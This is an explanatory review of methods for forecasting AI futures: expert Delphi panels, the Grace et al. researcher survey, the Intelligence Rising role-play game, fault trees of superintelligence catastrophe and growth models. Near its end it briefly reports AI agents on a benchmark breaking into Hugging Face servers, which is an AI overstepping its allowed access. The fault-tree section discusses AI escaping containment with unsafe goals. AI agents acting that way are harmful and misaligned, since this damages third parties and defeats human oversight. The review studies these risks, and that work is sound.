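The two scales measure different things, so the size of a gap between them has no exact meaning. The probability scores are also not very low where the gap is large. Global governance got 2.91, just below the neutral score of 3. The statement rated least probable was that regulation would drive companies away, so Ojanen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the experts viewed the most desirable measures as "most improbable". The scores suggest only that the panel strongly wanted global governance and citizen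 participation but did not firmly expect to get either.

The format of a question also mattered. Citizen participation scored 4.14 for desirability, but it came last when panel members ranked five priorities for AI governance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that doubts about feasibility explain the difference. However, the average positions were so close, from 2.81 for the first priority to 3.14 for the last, that the ranking left little to explain. Some respondents complained that the ranking questions were hard to answer, and the team dropped them in the second round.

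The team generally measured agreement by adding up the shares of the two neighbouring points on the scale that had attracted the most answers. A total above 80% counted as high consensus, above 70% as medium and above 60% as low. This measure is generous because the pair may include the neutral point. For example, when asked whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on large models, 41% answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral", which counted as high consensus.

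In a panel this small, a single answer can also change the reported level of consensus. In the second round, 80% of members opposed continued EU reliance on industry self-regulation, according to the published shares, and the paper labels this high consensus. Those shares match 16 of 20 answers. The average and spread in the appendix instead match 15 of 19, or 79%, which would be only medium consensus. The opposition was clear either way, but only one panel member came from the industry in question.

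The panel also rated what would help the AI Act keep up with new technology. Respondents rated adequate resources for enforcement authorities highest, with an average importance of 4.44 out of 5, followed by regular updates through secondary legislation (3.94), a technology-neutral definition of AI (3.61), and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision (3.39). Ojanen and colleagues conclude that future-proof regulation depends more on enforcement than on drafting, although the EU has put much of its effort into neutral wording and sandboxes. They concede that a panel with so few industry members may have had more faith in formal regulation than a balanced one, but think this finding holds because companies also want legal certainty. They may be right, though a company can want certainty without wanting a stronger enforcer. Five of the 19 respondents also worked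 for the European Commission or Parliament, and one would expect officials to favor well-funded authorities.

### Is it still a Delphi?

The team departed from usual practice by admitting seven new members in the second round and by giving the panel only general findings from the first round, not the full results. Ojanen and colleagues say that new members add perspectives, which is what a Policy Delphi is for. They also say that the first round had produced too much text to send back, that the second round dealt with more specific policies, and that newcomers could not have revised answers they had never given.

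The first reason is sound. A study that collects options does not need to keep the same members, although changing them makes it impossible to say whether the panel as a whole changed its mind. The reasons for withholding the results are weaker. Delphi organisers routinely condense long answers into a page or two of arguments, and a newcomer can respond to an argument as well as anyone else. Without such a summary, members had little chance to answer one another, so nobody knows which disagreements would have remained after discussion. In effect, the team ran two related surveys with overlapping membership. It saw no systematic differences between new and returning members, but with seven people in one group and twelve in the other, only a very large difference would have shown.

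The written comments come closest to what Turoff had in mind. One industry respondent found the AI Act too complex and its definitions too broad, while others thought that breadth gave the law the flexibility to last. One policymaker found the discussion of frontier safety partly reductive, but also saw it as the framework that could make international cooperation possible. An academic wanted €100 billion over ten years for a European public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre, and another wanted Europe to leave the AI race and ask what its societies need. A scenario writer could build a future around each of these positions, which would be hard to do with an average score, such as the panel's 3.42 for the importance of a new international scientific body for AI.

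### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Surveys produce numbers but don't let experts exchange arguments. The largest survey of AI researchers up to that time ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results two years later in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses and drew 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

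The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Other respondents were asked about the full automation of labor, defined as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

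Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, showing how the probability builds up over time, and then averaged the curves. The average curve for high-level machine intelligence reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The 2047 date need not match the middle respondent's answer, although writers often call it the median forecast. For the full automation of labor, the average curve reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% only in 2116.

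The dates 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ by 69 years. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents estimated dates for four specific ones, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case first may have led them to give later dates. A scenario writer who needs a year for "AI can do everything" can cite the same survey for either date.

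A smaller change in wording also shifted the forecasts substantially. Half of the respondents estimated when the chance would reach a given level ("in how many years will the chance be 50%?"), while the other half estimated the chance within a given number of years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The first group's average curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the second group's after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, so it depends partly on the researchers' decision to split the sample evenly.

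The change between surveys is more informative than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. In 2022, 738 researchers answered a very similar questionnaire, and their average forecasts were 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for the full automation of labor. In the 2023 survey, those dates were 13 and 48 years earlier. The 2023 sample covered more conferences, but respondents from the two original conferences gave similar answers to the rest, so the different mix of people does not explain the shift.

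The expected date for the full automation of labor changed far more between the two surveys than the dates for particular tasks. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, the expected date became only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it became later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the surveys, but these answers don't quite fit the explanation that researchers saw machines improve and updated all their expectations. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the date for full automation had moved in the other direction, from the 2130s to 2164.

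The averages are best read as a record of what AI researchers thought in October 2023, and Grace and colleagues do not present them as a reliable guide to what will happen. AI has since advanced faster than many of those researchers expected. A scenario set in 2040 can use the averages to show that experts once considered its premise reasonable. Treating 2047 as the year society changes would be a mistake, because the question left out adoption and therefore most of what companies, voters and regulators might do.

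### From judgments to a map

A forecast date alone does not show planners how transformative AI might come about. Gruetzemacher therefore proposed judgmental distillation mapping, a method for turning expert judgments into a map of future technologies. Each point on the map is a technology, and arrows show which technologies help bring about which others. The map can have six to 30 points, and its paths can lead to different kinds of transformative AI.

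The procedure starts with historical trends (such as the growth of computing power or patterns in patents and research papers), existing expert forecasts, and scenarios from interviews, workshops or an earlier round. A facilitator breaks this material into pieces that a specialist can absorb. Over several rounds of questionnaires and interviews, the facilitator asks the experts, for example, whether it is reasonable to extend a trend or whether progress in one field would speed up another. The facilitator gradually reduces the answers to a single map.

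Experts then forecast only the technologies at the edge of the map, those near enough to forecast with a Delphi, a prediction market or a team of skilled forecasters. They give each one a probability distribution over years. A computer then calculates dates for later technologies by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random date for each early technology from its distribution, follows the arrows to the later ones, and repeats this thousands of times.

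Suppose a robot that can do any household job requires both dexterous hands and reliable planning, and experts give each a 50% chance by 2032. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so the robot will probably arrive after 2032. If the same advance in computing would deliver both, the chance could be as high as 50%. If either component were enough by itself, the chance under independence would be 75%. The experts' estimates are the same in all three cases, so the result depends on how the facilitator's diagram links the components.

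The method's main attraction is that experts answer questions they know something about, and a reader can see which link in the map produces a late or early date and dispute it. Its main weakness is that facilitators have a great deal of room for their own judgment. Gruetzemacher acknowledges this, and also that the work needs many experts and preferably a whole team. The map also leaves out politics and economics, which planners in the larger framework add afterwards by writing conventional scenarios around it. Separately, the forecasters use what they learned from the mapping to choose questions and material for the next round, perhaps once a year.

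The 2019 article illustrated the method with a hypothetical map and randomly chosen dates. Gruetzemacher's July 2020 doctoral dissertation, which shares the title *Forecasting Transformative AI* with the expert survey, describes two new mapping techniques as "developed and demonstrated". In a paper a month later, Gruetzemacher and coauthors wrote that the techniques had yet to be demonstrated in practice. Perhaps they meant a more demanding test. A trial run by the inventor can show that a method is workable, but its accuracy can be checked only once its forecasts have come due. Gruetzemacher had suggested such a test in 2019, with forecasts one to three years ahead.

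### What forecasters asked of their own field

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study to find out what researchers on AI forecasting should work on. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 proposed questions and methods. After a round of comments, 12 of the 15 rated the combined list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The resulting research agenda, *Forecasting AI Progress*, was later published in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

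The experts rated how to validate forecasts of AI progress as the most important question (4.62), followed by how to use forecasts to inform decision-makers (4.54) and which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions (4.48). They also thought it important to learn how well long-term forecasting of AI can work (4.1), but rated this the least feasible question (2.13). Among methods, they rated combinations of statistics and judgment most important (4.52). The Delphi method itself got 3.69 and scenario analysis 3.59.

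Gruetzemacher and colleagues turned these ratings into proposals, some of them cheap to carry out. Researchers could ask decision-makers which past technology forecasts would have been useful to them. They could also run a Delphi with AI doctoral students on questions already open on the forecasting site Metaculus, and compare the results once the answers were known. Gruetzemacher had noted a year earlier that nobody had shown which way of questioning people works best for forecasting AI, and this would begin to fill that gap.

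Many panel members skipped items when rating the agenda, so between two and 11 people rated each one, and the top score for combined methods came from six people. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found signs that practitioners were more willing to take part than researchers. They reply that the study was exploratory and that the panel included a significant share of a very small field. This is a fair defence of the list of questions, but it does little to support their ranking.

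### Who answers, and do their errors cancel out?

Critics of expert studies usually first question who responded. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views, and they compared public information on samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no significant link with the answers, though respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

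Such a comparison cannot show whether two people with the same job and record differ in their opinions and in their willingness to answer. Grace and colleagues also reply that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. This makes it unlikely that enthusiasts or alarmists dominated the sample, but it also means that more than nine in ten respondents were estimating a date they had not thought about a great deal.

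The profession surveyed can affect the results more than the response rate does. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Ezra Karger and others asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. AI experts know more about the technology, while superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, and there is no agreed way to decide between their estimates for an event that has never happened. When the same researchers questioned college graduates, the answers differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of very unlikely events.

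Shared assumptions are a harder problem, because recruiting more people does not remove them. Averaging works when errors are independent, since one person's overestimate then offsets another's underestimate, but AI researchers read the same papers and react to the same product launches. If each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation ρ, the average of n experts has an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, the typical error of an average is 57% of a single expert's error with 29 people and 55% with 2,778, so nearly a hundred times as many respondents would barely improve accuracy. A larger sample does measure the profession's average opinion more precisely, which is why the confidence band around the 2023 average is narrower than the one for 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that individual opinions had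 not converged.

Defenders answer that experts may agree because they have seen the same good evidence, and that without them scenario writers would usually have to rely on their own guesses. As a partial remedy, organisers can include questions whose answers they already know or will soon learn, and give more weight to people who do well on them. This rewards good judgment about the near future, but people who forecast well two years ahead may not do so twenty years ahead.

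Small panels are easier to defend when the organisers want arguments. If one lawyer on a panel of 20 notices that two regulators would have conflicting powers, the point is just as strong even if the other 19 missed it. But leaving out a relevant group then does more harm than having few panellists, since nobody else may think of that group's objections. This defence also no longer holds once the organisers convert the answers into percentages and consensus levels, as Ojanen and colleagues did.

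Organisers cannot make every panel larger, because the supply of experts is limited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues advise researchers new to such studies to practise on students first, because they fear that badly run questionnaires would tire out the few experts needed for later forecasts.

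## What do researchers learn from role-play games?

Players in a role-play game have to respond to one another, whereas experts on a panel answer an organiser's questions. Each player takes the part of a president, a company head or an official and pursues that character's aims. Together they produce a scenario that no single person wrote. In one early AI game, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. The game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a mostly contented public living partly on a universal basic income, and press reports that somebody had built AGI. The sources for those reports were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

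Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), who describe that game in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, argue that games suit problems in which several parties with conflicting aims affect one another and nobody can list their options beforehand. They cite research showing that both experts and novices were very bad at forecasting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that acted out the roles came much closer to the actual decisions. That is good evidence for using role-play to forecast a particular dispute, but it may not carry over to games about AI, which cover a decade or more and have to assume how the technology develops.

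Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge had already compared role-play with eight other ways of exploring AI's future, in a review first published in 2019 and reissued as Avin (2024), *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. Novelists and filmmakers can imagine most freely, but they need to entertain, tend to give AI a robot's body, and are not held accountable for misleading their audience. Specialists know their own field in depth but predict poorly. Surveys record what people think but not why. Role-play lets people with different knowledge work through a future together, though it depends heavily on who takes part and on the facilitator's skill. Avin concluded that realistic, well-informed role-play was getting too little attention, and the review led directly to the game Intelligence Rising.

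### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The standard game has four teams, two playing governments (the United States and China) and two playing technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget, as well as a supply of AI researchers. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain the rules in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, published in *Futures*. A turn stands for two years and runs roughly as follows:

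1. The teams negotiate, in public or in private.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions. These can be anything the players can describe, such as bribing an engineer, proposing a treaty or nationalising a company. Because there are only two, a government that spends one on its re-election has one left for everything else.
3. Each team assigns its researchers to projects on a predefined technology tree. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Advances unlock products and capabilities, and many of these bring "concerns", harmful side effects that somebody has to deal with.
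4. The facilitator resolves all the choices at once, using dice where success is uncertain, and describes the new state of the world. Teams hear the results of their secret projects privately.

Two forms of radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, are at the top of the tree. One is AGI, which in the game means a system that acts on goals. The other is a large collection of specialised AI services. A team that deploys either one rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

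According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of introductory slides for players, a team wins if it safely develops one of these two technologies or leads by three points in one of its four scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or a team deploys an unsafe system. The slides list no victory that all the teams share. On each die, a five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, a team rolling one die succeeds 33% of the time, and a team rolling three succeeds 70%.

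Suppose Alphabet publicly signs a safety pledge and secretly puts all its researchers on the next level of the tree. In the same turn, the Chinese team hacks Alphabet to copy its work and finds proof that Alphabet has broken its pledge. China can publish the proof, use it as blackmail or cite it to justify an attack. Neither team planned this outcome, and a lone author might not have thought of it.

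### Forty-three games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. Three of the four authors (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox) ran the games, alone or together. Most games had eight to 12 players, but five had 20 to 60. Those five took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is widespread. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, student societies, think tanks, insurers and AI companies.

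In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This made their moves better informed, but many had probably met the standard arguments about AI races before playing. Of the 35 games with a recorded location, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. The client categories do not include government departments, although half the teams in the standard game play governments.

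After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating how strongly eleven themes had featured. Facilitators did this for 17 games (40%). For the other 26, they relied on memory and on any report they had written for the client. For the article, the three facilitators separately listed answers to three questions about lessons, recurring behaviour and changes in their own views. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers.

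This is a reasonable way to collect the impressions of three experienced people, but readers seldom learn how many of the 43 games something happened in, only that it was "most games" or "quite a few".

### What kept happening

The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns and, for each, listed the rules or game materials connected with it. The table below condenses their list.

| Pattern | What players did | What the rules supplied |
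|---|---|---|
| Espionage and cyberattacks | Stole research and behaved deceitfully in secret while condemning others in public | Cyber scores, secret actions, a cyber route to victory |
| Several winners | More than one team developed radically transformative AI on the final turn | A separate safety roll for each team |
| Company races | Urged governments to take safety seriously, then neglected it themselves until late | Victory through advanced AI, research capacity that safety work also uses |
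| Attacks by the runner-up | Tried to stop the leader just before it succeeded | Victory conditions, hard and cyber power |
| National blocs | Chinese teams acted almost as one, American teams allied more loosely | Governments and companies from the same two countries |
| Conflict over Taiwan | Blockaded or invaded, usually without deciding the game | Hard power, dependence on chips |
| Fragile cooperation | Rarely agreed to slow down, and often cheated when they did | A secret choice to comply or defect |
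| Late policy | Governments reacted to old problems while stability fell | New concerns with each advance, a stability score |
| American elections | Changes of president upset long-term plans | An election every two turns, decided partly by dice |
| Autonomous weapons | Washington and the companies argued, then often struck a deal | Such weapons as a capability on the tree |
| Hoarding | Competed for researchers, data and computing power | Research capacity as a score |
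| Supply shocks | Slowed AI progress without stopping it, and increased mistrust | Open-ended actions that reduce a rival's capacity |

In a typical game, according to the facilitators, companies race, often with their governments' backing. Agreements come late, under time pressure, and a breach or a stolen system then leads to conflict in the closing minutes. Global stability starts at seven out of ten and often falls to two or three by the fourth turn. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led the Chinese team to seize Taiwan's main chip factories.

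In the games that ended better, states built trust early, agreed on strict verification, or paused development before reaching the top of the game's technology tree. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

### Did the players do it, or the rules?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that companies' progress outpaces governments' ability to plan for it. However, they also state that they designed the game so that companies would "race ahead" unless governments took early action, so this pattern isn't an independent finding about companies and governments. The players' choices are more informative. The government teams seldom took the action needed to prevent this outcome, or took it too late. But the players were mostly AI specialists and students limited to two actions a turn, and a real ministry can do more than that in two years.

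The speed of progress was also a design decision. The designers set it faster than their own median estimates so that players would feel that AI might advance sooner than they expected, and so that the politics would still be recognisable when it did. In 2020, Avin and colleagues also gave the reason that faster progress made the setting more engaging and dramatic. Avin's review had treated the need to entertain as a weakness of fiction, and here it affected a research tool. The designers told players about this after every game. By 2025 they found that the accelerated timeline had been closer to reality than their actual estimates. The assumed speed still can't serve as evidence that governments will be too slow, since a slower timeline would have given them more time.

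The breakdown of agreements reflects both the players' choices and the game's rules. When teams signed a treaty to slow down or develop AI jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply or try to defect. Usually at least one defected. The question reminded players that they could cheat, and a team that complied was likely to lose to a rival. Real governments can also cheat in secret, so the rule is defensible. Running the game with a reward for all teams if the treaty held would show how much of the cheating came from the scoring.

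A facilitators' ruling may also explain much of China's advantage in the games. The study found that the Chinese side coordinated better because it could nationalise its companies more easily, and that nationalisation gave the best chance of reaching the winning conditions. But when the American team tried to nationalise a company, facilitators made it pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or in the courts. These checks may well be realistic, but they reflect the facilitators' judgment about American politics, which was an input to the game and not a finding from it. Players on the Chinese teams did draw together without instructions, which is closer to an observation about behaviour. But the players were mainly European and American, so it shows how they imagine China.

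No team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that chance in almost every game and many players knew the risks well and spoke about them in character. This is the most striking behaviour in the games, and it is harder to attribute to the rules alone. The incentives did favour deployment, since the evening was nearly over, a rival might deploy first, and a bad roll harmed no real people. Real executives would have more to lose by deploying an unsafe system, but also far more to gain from a safe one. I would not be comfortable dismissing the idea that they too would decline to delay, but it remains a hypothesis.

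### Designers, facilitators and authors

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators pushed the stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the article. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly swapped lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. Clients paid for about half of the games.

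A facilitator's views matter most when a player tries something the rules don't cover. If an American company sues to stop a government takeover, for example, the facilitator has to decide at once how likely it is to win, and the facilitator's view of the courts becomes part of the scenario. Over dozens of games, a facilitator sees the consequences of the same view many times, which can feel like confirmation. The researchers report that running the games made them considerably more worried about an AI race leading to war. That change may have come from what they learned from players or from watching their own assumptions play out.

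Researchers also hope the games will persuade people. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that Gruetzemacher wanted to bring the game to members of the Trump administration to help them realise that developers must coordinate. CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Cambridge centre where Avin works, lists making radically transformative AI "feel more plausible" as the first of the game's aims. A teaching game may reasonably have a message, but researchers who treat its outcomes as data have to show that the message did not produce them.

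### Four kinds of policy game

How much a built-in assumption matters depends on what the game is for. Elizabeth Bartels, in a 2020 dissertation at RAND's graduate school, distinguished four kinds of game that can inform policy, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- **System exploration** draws out experts' mental models of a problem and how it might develop. It is evidence of what those experts believe, including beliefs they would not have thought to mention in an interview.
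- **Alternative conditions** games put players in situations that differ in some respect and compare their decisions. If the groups are otherwise alike, the comparison can show that the condition affected what people did.
- **Innovation** games look for new options. One good idea is enough, and it makes no difference whether it came up in one game or forty, because analysts can examine it afterwards on its merits.
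- **Evaluation** games judge players' actions against a standard, such as whether a crisis team warned the public in time. They are evidence about performance under the conditions of the game, and only as good as the standard.

Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and as research it comes closest to system exploration. It works well enough for that purpose. For example, the facilitators noticed that one bloc often led in research while the other led in cyber power, so years of progress could be stolen in a single turn. A security official can check that idea against real laboratories without relying on the game's dice rolls. The game was less useful for producing new policies, since government players often struggled to think of inventive regulation.

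The claim that races are destabilising is causal, so testing it requires an alternative conditions game. All 43 games included the conditions for a race, which left no games without them for comparison. Bartels had warned sponsors about such mismatches between a claim and the type of game used in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, published in War on the Rocks. Broad questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones more often produce specific hypotheses.

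### Varying the rules and the referee

A stronger study could first vary the victory conditions. Organisers would randomly assign groups to play under the present rules or under rules that let all teams win together, then count how many treaties hold. With 20 games of each kind, all including a treaty, a team might defect in 16 games under the present rules and eight under the new ones. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. If the numbers were 16 and 13, chance would do so nearly half the time. A programme as large as the existing one could therefore detect a big effect of the rules but would probably miss a modest one.

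*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 study, randomly paired anonymous participants as rival companies. In each of at least five rounds, they could develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever had made the most development steps at the end achieved "technological supremacy". The study found that falling behind drove unsafe development, which fits the facilitators' impression that competitors who lag behind take dangerous risks. No facilitator could have steered the players towards this result. But such control also left players no way to propose a treaty, spy or call an election, so the experiment can test a suspected cause but is unlikely to reveal an unexpected one.

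The referee needs testing as well, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tests AI referees by keeping the players' moves fixed. Its test game has seven roles and is about an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each move, the referee sets a difficulty and a modifier, and the move succeeds if a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty. With no modifier, a difficulty of 10 gives a 55% chance of success and a difficulty of 15 gives 30%, so a modest difference in the referee's judgment can change how the story unfolds. The researchers wrote down their predictions before seeing any results.

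The makers of Intelligence Rising could do the same with people by sending one script of moves to ten facilitators, including some who doubt that AI will advance quickly and some from China, and comparing their rulings. Larger wargames often leave such decisions to a "white cell", a separate group of adjudicators, partly so that players do not suspect the facilitator of bias. Independent readers could also code full records of every game without knowing which rules applied.

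Other teams would also choose different roles. In the early free-form games, Avin's team tried adding actors who neither built nor regulated advanced AI, and found that they had little effect on the outcome. That finding again depended on the facilitators' rulings. In another AI game, played over nine rounds at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA), five teams represented world powers and technology companies, joined by an environmental activist and an investigative journalist who could expose questionable deals. If publicity changed the course of that game, the absence of the public from Intelligence Rising would matter more than its designers thought. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run AI games so that they can compare lessons.

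The facilitators believe that many players left with more humility about planning and a stronger sense that great change is possible. CSER describes surveys before and after play, but in 2025 the team still listed the results as forthcoming. Such surveys would need a comparison group, perhaps people who spent the same four hours reading and discussing the same material. They would also need questions with known answers, for instance about how export controls or safety tests work. A player who comes away more convinced that AI will transform the world has not necessarily learned anything, because that is a premise of the game.

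## How do causal and economic models produce scenarios?

Modelers must state their assumptions first and then work out what follows, whereas the facilitator of a game introduces assumptions one ruling at a time and most are never written down. Researchers have built scenarios of advanced AI with two kinds of model: fault trees, which trace how a disaster could happen, and economic growth models, which project output and wages from assumptions about automation.

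### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from one bad outcome, the "top event", and works backwards to the events that could combine to cause it. Engineers have long used such trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. Gates connect the events. Under an AND gate, every event must happen for the event above to happen, while under an OR gate one is enough. If the events are independent, meaning that none of them makes another more or less likely, the probabilities are:

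- AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula takes the chance that none of the events happens and subtracts it from 1.

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used a tree diagram to show how superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects, could cause a global catastrophe. The catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, containment fails, human attempts to make the system's goals safe fail, the system does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. Further down the tree, OR gates show alternative ways to meet a condition. For example, the seed AI could be a novel design, a software emulation of a human brain, or something else.

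A much smaller tree shows the arithmetic. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Event | How it comes about | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI exists | Novel design (30%) OR brain emulation (10%) | 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% |
| Containment fails | Basic event | 50% |
| Goals are unsafe | Basic event | 40% |
| Catastrophe | All three of the above (AND) | 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 7.4% |

Halving the chance that containment fails would halve the risk, to 3.7%, while halving the chance of brain emulation would only reduce it to 6.7%, because the other route could still lead to a seed AI.

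An analyst can see part of this without numbers by finding what *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) calls minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. The small tree has two such sets. One includes a novel design and the other includes brain emulation, but both include failed containment and unsafe goals, so preventing either of these two shared events would block every route.

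Barrett and Baum assign no probabilities, because many of the values are highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would take much more research. They consider five interventions, including review boards for risky research and measures that confine the AI, and mark which events each might affect. Their employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, notes that the effectiveness of each intervention can be estimated if later research supplies the probabilities.

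Many of the OR gates also include an "other" branch for routes nobody has thought of. This makes the list formally complete, but it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that branch's probability. Shell's planners had refused to use probabilities for much the same reason.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than the probabilities. Suppose developers try to make an AI's goals safe both before launch and while it is improving itself, and each attempt independently has a 30% chance of failing. If either attempt is sufficient, the goals are unsafe only if both fail (an AND gate), which has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% chance. If both are necessary, one failure is enough (an OR gate), and the chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%. Barrett and Baum did not know which was right, so they labelled this gate "AND/OR?" and suggested calculating the tree both ways.

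Their text on containment shows how easy it is to specify the wrong gate. They first write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail. The next sentence, meant as a restatement, requires both to fail. Only the second version fits their definition, since success at either stage would keep the system from gaining control.

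### When failures share a cause

The 7.4% risk of catastrophe in the small tree depends on the events being independent, and failures of AI safety probably would not be. Suppose there is an even chance that laboratories race one another. In a race, containment fails with a probability of 80% and goals are unsafe with a probability of 70%. Without a race, the probabilities are 20% and 10%. The overall chances are still 50% and 40%, as in the table. But the chance that both happen rises from 20% to (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 2 = 29%, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 7.4% to 10.7%.

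If the two failures were linked differently, the same 50% and 40% probabilities could produce any risk from zero to 14.8%. The possible error from assuming independence grows with the number of conditions. Six conditions with a 50% chance each have a joint probability of 1.6% if they are independent and 50% if they always occur together. Under an OR gate, a shared cause lowers the combined probability instead of raising it. If brain emulation arrives only in futures that also bring a novel design, the chance of a seed AI falls from 37% to 30%.

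Analysts can avoid assuming independence by estimating the probability of each event given that the earlier events have happened. In the race example, goals are unsafe in 58% of the cases in which containment fails, and 0.5 × 0.58 is again 29%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that multiplying conditional probabilities is always valid, but calls the result an accounting identity and not a risk estimate. Analysts still need a source for the conditional probabilities. Ratings like those that Kilian and colleagues collected would not work, because their respondents judged each condition separately. Another option is a Bayesian network, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes as a graphical model of the probabilistic relationships among a set of variables. The race would then be a separate variable linked to both failures.

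Uncertainty about the inputs also makes a model's results hard to summarize. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability seems equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average risk is 6.5%, but in three of the four possible cases it is 0.5% or less. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, argues that averages mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%, but Bates preferred to say that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. That describes the typical case fairly, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention should still consider the average, because the expected loss depends on it.

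### Why wages can rise and then fall

Some economic estimates are also little more than a multiplication. According to the notes to *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast by the research network CEPR, the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of jobs that AI is likely to affect, the fraction of tasks in those jobs that it could do, and the productivity gain per task, and got about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. Anton Korinek, another economist, considers this a reasonable description of the AI that existed in 2024. A model of AI that keeps taking over more tasks has to let the share of automated tasks grow.

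The model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and orders them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and this limit rises over time. Tasks complement one another, so doing more of one is a poor replacement for doing another. In the numerical examples, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is 0.5.

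At that value, the model's equation for output becomes quite simple. With K units of capital, L workers, productivity A and an automated share a of all tasks, output is

Y = A / [a²/K + (1 − a)²/L],

and the wage is what one more worker would add to output. With A = 1, four units of capital and one worker, the results are:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
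| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 1.51 | 98% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 60% | 4.00 | 2.56 | 64% |
| 80% | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

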